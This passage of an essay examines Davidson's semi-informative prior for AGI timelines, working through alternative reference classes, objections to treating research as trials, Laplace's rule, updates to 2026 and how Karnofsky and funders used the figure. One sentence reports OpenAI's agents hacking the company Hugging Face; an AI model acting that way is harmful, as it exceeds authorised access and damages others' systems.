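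He also thought the report should discuss related work, including economists' models of breakthroughs and attempts to estimate the likelihood of disasters. He gave the Doomsday Clock as an example of the second, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses to show how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe. The clock is a weak parallel because a committee sets it by looking at current events and doesn't assign a probability.

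Hanson (2020) discussed presentation in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*. He wrote that the introduction to an ideal mathematical paper states the assumptions and conclusions clearly enough that a reader who trusts the authors can skip the rest. In less ideal papers, he wrote, "key assumptions are scattered throughout the paper" and readers have to search for them.

In the edition published three months later, the summary of Davidson's report describes the central estimate as putting 15% of the weight on a start date of 2000. Readers still have to consult the appendix to learn that this 15% is the evolutionary anchor, the rule that contributes most to the final figure. Someone who read only the summary would mistake a hypothesis about brains and natural selection for a modest adjustment to the start date.

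### Other reference classes

Davidson reports that reviewers suggested many alternative reference classes. One was "crazy-hard ancient ambitions", such as immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon. Others included hard business problems and the time between a technology's inception and its realisation, for instance from Charles Babbage's designs for a mechanical computer to Alan Turing.

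The table below gives a rough idea of what these classes might imply. The calculations use Davidson's formula with one virtual success and a 1956 start date, but the readings of history are only illustrative.

| Reference class | Reading | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient ambitions, counting every year alike | One success among six ambitions since 5000 BC | 1/42,000 | 0.04% |
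| Ancient ambitions, corrected for slow progress | The same, with about 250 modern years of effort on each | 1/1500 | 1.0% |
| Inception to realisation: flight | 2,000 years from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers | 1/2001 | 0.8% |
| Inception to realisation: computers | 100 years from Babbage to Turing | 1/101 | 8.9% |
| Hard business problems | A fifth of them solved within 20 years | 1/81 | 10% |

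Using ancient ambitions as the reference class would lower the estimate, but only to about the bottom of Davidson's range after the correction for slow progress. This class also has the opposite bias to his list of successful technologies. It makes ambitious goals look harder than they are, because it tends to leave out the ones that were achieved. People in antiquity wanted to fly, to cure infections and to speak to someone far away, and we no longer think of those ambitions as crazy because someone achieved them.

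The time from inception to realisation could move the estimate either way, depending on what counts as inception. This class also includes only technologies that eventually worked. Hard business problems would probably raise the estimate, since companies tend to choose problems they hope to solve before their investors lose patience. The fifth in the table is a guess, and a proper figure would need a record of the problems that companies gave up on. Hard business problems fit one part of Davidson's definition of AGI better than his own classes do, because AGI has to cost no more than human labour, and lowering the cost of something that already works is a typical business problem.

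Halpern also thought Davidson was too quick to discount mathematical conjectures. He agreed that proving one is neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI, but considered the data relevant to how often breakthroughs occur in general. Giving conjectures more weight would raise the calendar-year estimate from 4.2% towards 6.4%. He had little confidence in any of the numbers, partly because the answer depends heavily on what one calls a breakthrough.

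A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the same prior should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, accurate forecasts more than ten years ahead, and treatments that extend life faster than people age. Davidson agreed that the framework isn't specific to AGI. This lowers his highest forecast, because he had capped the first-trial probability by assuming that only about ten such technologies were under development. If 0.5 successes are expected per decade, adding these four technologies lowers the cap for a field with 64 failed years from 1/127 to about 1/207, and the highest forecast for 2036 from 7.8% to 5.6%.

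The framework might seem to give absurdly high probabilities to miracles if it can be applied to any goal. Davidson replies that goals such as the coming of the Messiah or the discovery of the philosopher's stone call for different inputs. No serious scientific field is pursuing them, so the first-trial probability should be lower. People have been waiting or searching for a very long time, so there are more failures to count. The chance that the goal is impossible deserves more weight, because no existing example suggests it can be achieved, as the human brain does for AGI. The resources devoted to these goals are also not growing as they are in AI research. He adds that some events, such as the colonisation of Mars, would have obvious precursors, and that it makes more sense to forecast when those will appear.

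Suppose a forecaster gives the philosopher's stone a first-trial probability of 1/3000 and an 80% initial chance of being impossible, then updates on 2,000 years of failure. The resulting chance of finding it in the next 16 years is about 0.04%. That is low enough to pass the test, but only because the forecaster already thought the idea absurd and chose the inputs accordingly. The framework turns a judgement about feasibility into a forecast, but the forecaster has to supply that judgement.

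### Whether research is a series of trials

The most common complaint about the model is that AI research doesn't consist of independent attempts with the same chance of success. Davidson says he discusses this most fully in his reply to Hajek and Strasser. A LessWrong reader raised the same objection in response to Epoch AI's explainer and called any conclusions drawn from the model worthless. The reader argued that if every trial has the same chance of success, each failure leaves the field exactly where it was, so research never brings AGI any closer. The reader also asked what it would even mean for a trusted oracle to announce that the model was correct and that p, the chance of success in each trial, was 0.5.

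If p were 0.5 with yearly trials, the chance of 64 failures in a row by 2020 would be about 1 in 18 billion billion, so p must be far lower. A p of 1/300 fits the record, but it still implies something the reader finds absurd, that researchers in their two-hundredth year, with everything earlier generations had learned, would be no more likely to succeed than the people at Dartmouth.

Another reader defended the assumption by pointing to models of innovation in which each paper, patent or experiment has about the same chance of success. For example, Thomas Edison tested thousands of materials for the filament of his light bulb. Carbonised cotton would have worked even if he had tried it early on, and until he reached it, each new material was about as promising as the last.

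The critic answered that Edison joined the effort to invent electric lighting near its end. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light however long they tried. Humphry Davy had an incandescent bulb early in the nineteenth century, and the first patent came about 40 years before Edison's work. In the critic's view, every invention follows this pattern: the first attempts have practically no chance, later ones have little more, and success becomes almost inevitable once the prerequisites exist. A constant chance might describe Edison's few years of testing, but not the whole century of work on electric lighting.

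The critic's account is more convincing as a description of how inventions happen. But it weakens the forecast less, because the critic says the threshold becomes clear in hindsight. A forecaster in 1956 who expected such a threshold but had no idea when it would come would have had to spread the probability over many decades. If that forecaster gave AGI a 25% chance in the first century, with the probability spread evenly across the years or rising steadily, the forecast for 2036 would be 4.8% or 6.4% respectively, close to Davidson's 4.2%. The objection is much stronger for someone who can see which prerequisites are in place, because that person has a reason to put the threshold in one decade rather than another.

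The critic conceded that a series of trials might be acceptable at this level of abstraction, but still thought it senseless to talk about the probability of a "first trial", let alone to base every later forecast on it. The light bulb illustrates the difficulty, since it took nearly a century counting from the first prototype, 40 years from the first patent, and only a few years from Edison's first test. Davidson's method depends somewhat less on a first trial than the critic supposes, because a forecaster can start from the chance of success within a century, which is meaningful even if no single year was the first. But the forecaster must still choose a date from which to count the century, and that choice changes what the historical cases seem to show.

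### In defence of Laplace's rule

Another reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that Davidson had dismissed Laplace's rule too quickly. The rule's 50% chance of AGI in the first year looks absurd now, but the organisers of the Dartmouth conference were extremely optimistic. They proposed that ten people spend two months trying to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves.

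Davidson wasn't sure that the participants would have put AGI at 50% within a year and over 90% within a decade, and he thought they would have been wrong to do so. He accepted their optimism as some reason for a higher first-trial probability. But the proposal is weak evidence even for that, because it predicted a significant advance on one or more of the problems over the summer, which is far short of solving all of them.

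The reader also calculated that if we rule out AGI through the end of 2028, Laplace's rule gives about a 10% chance by 2036, close to Davidson's 8%. Davidson replied that his 8% rules out AGI only through the end of 2020, and that ruling it out through 2028 would lower the figure to about 4%. His high estimate would be about 9%, but only because it is based on unusually fast growth in research and computation, which Laplace's rule doesn't include. Based on calendar years alone, Laplace's rule gives 8/81, or 9.9%, and Davidson's framework gives 8/379, or 2.1%.

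The two agreed that the choice of unit hardly affects the forecast for 2036, but Davidson pointed out that by the time the unit stops mattering, Laplace's rule assigns a high probability to AGI having arrived. With years counted from 1956, the rule gives a 98.5% probability that AGI would have arrived by 2020.

That failed prediction is decisive for someone undecided between the two approaches. If a forecaster in 1956 gave equal weight to Laplace's rule and to a first-trial probability of 1/300, Laplace's rule would have less than 2% of the weight by 2020, and the combined forecast for 2036 would be 4.5%. Davidson made a similar point with a 20% initial weight on AGI being impossible and the rest on Laplace's rule. By 2020 impossibility would have about 94% of the weight, and the forecast for 2036 would drop to 1.1%. (His reply gives 92% and 1.6%, which don't follow from yearly trials.) With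 the same 20% on impossibility but a first-trial probability of 1/100 instead of Laplace's 1/2, the forecast would be 6.3%.

The reader's best argument was that Davidson might be counting the same evidence twice. He lowers the first-trial probability because AGI is "highly ambitious", then lowers the forecast again because of the years of failure. But perhaps we only know that AGI is ambitious because people have failed to build it. Davidson answered that the description would already have fit in 1956, since AGI would automate nearly all labour, and that he had struggled to find reference classes that supported anything above 1/50. He admitted that knowing about the failures might still have influenced his range, in which case the range is too low.

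If the starting value of 1/300 already takes all 64 failures into account, the model counts them twice and its forecast is too low. With one virtual success, removing them from the starting value raises it to 1/236, and the forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.1%. At the top of Davidson's range, the same correction turns 1/100 into 1/36 and raises the forecast from 8.9% to 14%. Double counting could therefore matter for people who start with a high probability, but correcting it leaves the central estimate far below the 20% given by Laplace's rule.

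### Who asks about AGI, and when

A different argument for short timelines, also from a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, is based on the growing number of people who ask when AGI will arrive. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed that if we observe something at a random moment in its existence, it will probably last about as long again, which resembles Laplace's rule. The reader pointed out that people interested in the timing of AI are not spread evenly between the first idea of AI and its arrival, since there are far more of them now than in 1960. If their number keeps growing exponentially until AGI arrives, half of all the people who ever ask will do so within the last doubling period, so anyone asking today should expect AGI to be near.

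If the number of people asking grows at 11% a year, the rate Davidson uses for AI researchers, it doubles about every seven years. Reweighting his calendar-year prior by the chance that a randomly chosen asker would be alive today would then raise the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to more than 80%. But the same reasoning, applied in 1956, would have put the probability of AGI within 16 years above 80%. It repeats the main fault of Laplace's rule and would keep giving roughly the same answer for as long as interest in AGI kept growing.

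Defenders could reply that most of the people who ever use the argument will be right, because most of them live near the end. That is true if interest grows exponentially until AGI arrives, but it doesn't settle whether people who know today's date should think of themselves as random members of the group. If AGI arrives in fourteen years rather than seven, there will be twice as many askers in total. A randomly chosen asker is then half as likely to be one of today's, which favours the earlier date by two to one. But there are also twice as many chances to be an asker at all. For anyone who counts that as evidence for the later date, the two factors cancel and the forecast doesn't change.

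## Evidence the prior leaves out and how the number has been used

Most people who forecast AGI start from what AI systems can already do, but Davidson's isolated forecaster knows nothing about the achievements or methods of AI research. The forecaster therefore can't extrapolate recent progress, compare AI systems with people, or judge what fraction of the work is done. Davidson also excludes estimates of the computation AGI would need (though his own biological hypotheses don't strictly follow this rule), comparisons between AI systems and the structure of the brain, and arguments from physical limits or theorems in computer science. The forecaster can't even rule out AGI before 2023 on the grounds that the best systems of 2021 are still some way off.

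Davidson treats expert opinion unevenly. He accepts a 2017 survey of AI researchers as evidence that AGI is possible, but ignores the dates they gave for its arrival.

### When the prior is useful

Davidson distinguishes between whether his framework applies to a project and whether it is worth using. It applies when the permitted evidence suggests neither a particular duration nor a deadline, and when we are deeply uncertain about how hard the project is. He thinks someone could even use it to forecast when the United States might have a socialist revolution. It wouldn't suit forecasting the date of the next British election, which must happen by a fixed deadline.

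The framework can be useless even where it applies. For example, if Apple has announced the release date of the next iPhone, a prior over release dates adds nothing. A good measure of progress can also make the prior unnecessary. The number of transistors on a chip has risen fairly steadily, so extending the trend gives an estimate of when it will pass some threshold.

For AGI, the prior's value depends on how far we trust the excluded evidence. There is much more of that evidence now than in 2021, but there is still no agreed scale for measuring progress from today's systems to AGI. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes some attempts to measure how well AI models handle messy work, including simulated vending-machine businesses, an "AI Village" that organises live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government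 paperwork. 80,000 Hours counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. People have more reason to use Davidson's prior if they doubt that success on well-defined tasks will soon carry over to messy ones, because otherwise that success is strong evidence about AGI and they have little need for the prior.

### Adjusting the prior

In an appendix, Davidson sketches how four kinds of evidence might change someone's estimate, without putting a number on any of them.

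The first piece of evidence the prior leaves out is the state of AI. In 2021, AI systems were not close to matching people at running a company, writing a novel, doing scientific research or being a good parent. Davidson therefore thought the chance of AGI in the next few years was lower than his framework implied. How much lower, and for how long, depends on how wide the gap seems, how fast it is closing, how steady progress will be, and how confident one is in these judgments.

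Surveys of AI researchers and Cotra's work on computation both gave higher probabilities than Davidson's framework, so he thought that anyone who trusted them should raise their estimate. Economic trends could justify raising or lowering it. US output per person has grown at a strikingly steady rate for 150 years, which is some reason to doubt that a technology capable of transforming growth is near. But several models based on a much longer stretch of history predict that growth will speed up a great deal this century. Davidson's later, separate report on the subject found no good economic reason to dismiss the possibility of transformative AI this century, according to Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*.

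Bayes' rule gives the strength of the extra evidence needed to raise the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 50%. A probability of 8% means odds of 8 to 92, so the evidence would have to be 92/8, or 11.5, times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as it is otherwise. The ratio would be 4.6 starting from Davidson's high estimate of 18%, and 99 starting from his low estimate of 1%.

Instead of this calculation, Davidson suggests moving towards the surveys to the extent that one trusts them, and he says in his shorter post that his overall view would put some weight on each approach. That amounts to averaging, which can count the outside view twice. Suppose a specialist puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 50%. If she started from about 8% and then adjusted for what she knows about AI, averaging her answer with 8% to get 29% discounts her knowledge for no good reason. If she never considered how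 long ambitious projects usually take, it makes more sense to lower her figure.

### The forecast at the end of 2026

Almost six of the sixteen years in Davidson's forecast have passed. Coefficient Giving's copy of the report has a note that some of its content may be outdated, but the central estimate is still 8%.

Davidson did work out how that estimate would change if nobody had built AGI by 2025: it falls from 8.0% to 4.6%. In 2021 this was a calculation for people who thought the state of AI already ruled out AGI in the next five years. Now it needs only the record of what happened. (His inputs actually give 7.3% for the starting figure, so the fall is probably a little smaller than it looks.)

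The calendar-year model shows most clearly what the passing of time does. If 2026 also ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failed years, and ten will remain until the end of 2036:

10 / (300 + 70 + 9) = 10/379 ≈ 2.6%

For the next sixteen years, from 2027 to 2042, the chance is:

16 / (300 + 70 + 15) = 16/385 ≈ 4.2%

In 2020 the model gave 16/379 for the years to 2036. The numerator has since fallen to 10 because ten years remain instead of sixteen, while the denominator is the same because it counts past and future years alike. The probability for the next sixteen years, counted from the current year, has changed little because six more failures add little to the 299 virtual ones the forecaster began with. The probability for the next year has fallen only from 1/364 to 1/370.

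The drop from 4.2% to 2.6% is therefore almost no evidence about whether AI progress has been disappointing. It would have been the same if AI had made no progress since 2020 or had come within a month of AGI. Forecasts for distant dates change much less. On the same model, the chance of AGI by 2100 falls only from 18% to 17%.

The next table updates all six rules in Davidson's central estimate to the end of 2026, assuming research effort keeps growing at 11% a year and Grok 4 is still the largest system. The last two columns give the chance of AGI by 2036 for two levels of spending on the largest system.

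| Rule | Weight after no AGI by 2026 | $1 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 34% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Research effort | 26% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Computation, based on research effort | 4% | 2.3% | 6.1% |
| Computation, lifetime anchor | 6% | 2.8% | 7.4% |
| Computation, evolutionary anchor | 16% | 4.2% | 11% |
| AGI is impossible | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| **Combined** | | **3.1%** | **4.6%** |

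With $1 billion of spending, the central estimate falls from 7.3% to 3.1%. The fall is steeper than in the calendar-year model because about three-quarters of the growth in computation that Davidson expected by 2036 has already happened.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

These updates all assume that nobody has built AGI yet. Hardly anyone would have disputed that in 2021, but as AI systems become stronger, whether it is true depends more on how AGI is defined.

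A record benchmark score wouldn't be enough to meet Davidson's definition of AGI. In its 2026 review, 80,000 Hours finds that models still struggle with complex, real-world tasks, so they fall short of that definition. 80,000 Hours recorded the review before OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, so it doesn't cover the newest systems. Counting 2026 as a success would still require showing that programs could take over nearly all kinds of cognitive work, including messy work, at human cost or less.

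Even slight doubt about this matters more than most of Davidson's inputs. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AGI already exists, and otherwise accepts the 3.1%, should put the chance of AGI by 2036 at:

5% + 95% × 3.1% ≈ 8%

That cancels the effect of the last six years on the central estimate. The framework can't help settle the doubt, because the success or failure of each trial is an input to it.

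### Karnofsky's burden of proof

Karnofsky used Davidson's figure in a series of blog posts arguing that the 21st century could be the most important in history. The posts are about PASTA, his term for transformative AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological progress. AGI would be able to do this, so PASTA should be at least as likely as AGI by any given date.

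Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, set Davidson's results beside a survey of AI researchers, Cotra's model based on biological anchors, and his own view:

| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's prior | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | more than 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Karnofsky's own view | more than 10% | about 50% | about 67% |

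(The researchers were asked about human-level machine intelligence, and a minority who got a differently worded question gave much later dates.)

Karnofsky treats the survey and Cotra's model as estimates of when transformative AI will arrive, but he uses Davidson's prior to decide how strong the evidence must be before we believe a forecast that sounds wild. Many people feel that the arguments for transformative AI this century would have to be overwhelming. One argument for this is that humanity may have existed for thousands of centuries and may have many more ahead, so any particular century has perhaps a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. Davidson's prior starts far higher, because people have been trying to build AGI for only a few decades and the effort over the next few could be large compared with all the effort so far.

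Karnofsky concludes that Davidson's probabilities are lower than his own, "but not much lower", and so don't impose an enormous burden of proof. That is right for 2036, since moving from Davidson's 8% to Karnofsky's 10% takes evidence only 1.3 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. But he understates the gap for the later dates. Moving from 13% to 50% by 2060 takes evidence nearly seven times as likely, and moving from 20% to two-thirds by 2100 takes evidence eight times as likely. Good evidence about AI could be that strong, but his forecasts for 2060 and 2100 depend on it far more than his forecast for 2036 does.

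*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an outside check written for a competition run by Training for Good, found his probabilities reasonable given the technical reports he cited. This supports his reading of the reports more than the reports themselves.

### Whether funders gave it too much weight

In *Literature review of TAI timelines*, Sevilla, Wynroe and Atkinson (2023) compared several models and forecasts of transformative AI for Epoch AI. Their team rated Davidson's model the best of those that take the outside view. Epoch AI puts the model's median date after 2100, far later than those of the leading alternatives, which are 2052 for Cotra's biological anchors and 2043 for Samotsvety, a group of forecasters who relied on judgement. By Epoch AI's reading, Davidson's model doesn't reach even a 10% chance of AGI until around 2044.

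Readers disagreed about how much weight to give the prior in light of gaps like these. One who commented on the review thought that most AI forecasters were in an echo chamber, and therefore gave outside views like Davidson's much more weight. In a separate online discussion, a critic complained that funders already gave Davidson's prior far too much weight. The critic had the impression that Open Philanthropy and the average funder expected AGI to take two or three times as long as the typical AI safety researcher did. The critic suspected that funders dismissed the researchers' views as a selection effect, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to go into AI safety.

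Open Philanthropy commissioned work like Davidson's to guide its grants, so the worry is reasonable. But the critic offered no evidence of how much weight funders gave the prior, and the figures Karnofsky published while co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy are well above it for 2060 and 2100. Another participant replied that selection effects work in both directions, because people outside the field avoid short timelines for fear of sounding like cranks. That participant preferred to argue about the underlying disagreement, which was mainly over how much computation AGI would take.

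The critic also argued that the prior had already failed. AI researchers had long aimed at the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, and the critic thought they had now solved the engineering problems involved. The critic said that a method that didn't predict this should be discarded.

Davidson's central inputs would have given the Turing test an 18% chance of being passed by the end of 2022, counting calendar years from 1956. Events with an 18% chance happen often, and the Turing test deserves a higher first-trial probability than AGI because it is an easier goal. If machines can now pass it, that is a good reason to think AGI is closer than the prior implies, but it is the kind of evidence Davidson left out and expected people to add.

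### Why a gap from other forecasts doesn't refute the prior

Specialists' forecasts have remained far above the prior. In January 2026, one of the forecasters who built the timelines model for *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, updated his median date for AGI to January 2035. His definition is stricter than Davidson's in one respect, since it requires AI to outperform top human experts. He would need evidence about thirty times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't to move from the re-dated 3.1% to even odds at around the same date.

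That might be a reasonable judgement about the evidence or an overconfident one, but the size of the gap doesn't show which. A prior that leaves out AI's capabilities ought to differ from a forecast based mainly on them, since the extra evidence would be worthless if the two always agreed.

The specialist's forecast also moves much more than the prior. His median was 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July and 2035 in November, as he corrected and rebuilt his model. In Davidson's calendar-year model, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance moves two years later for each year that passes without AGI, and nothing else that happens in AI can change it. This stability comes from ignoring evidence, so it doesn't make the prior more accurate, but it does make the prior a useful check on a model whose median moved four years in seven months.

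We would learn little from whether AGI arrives by 2036 about whether 8% was a sensible estimate for someone who knew only what the isolated forecaster knew. If one forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving by then and another gives it 50%, its arrival would favour the second forecast by about 6 to 1, and its absence would favour the first by less than 2 to 1.

A fairer test would apply the method to many technologies. Davidson proposes collecting the developments that people in 1920 thought would be important in the twentieth century and checking how well his method would have forecast them. If the method is well calibrated, about 8% of the developments it gives an 8% chance should have arrived within the forecast period. A much higher share would suggest that his first-trial probabilities are too low, regardless of what happens with AGI.
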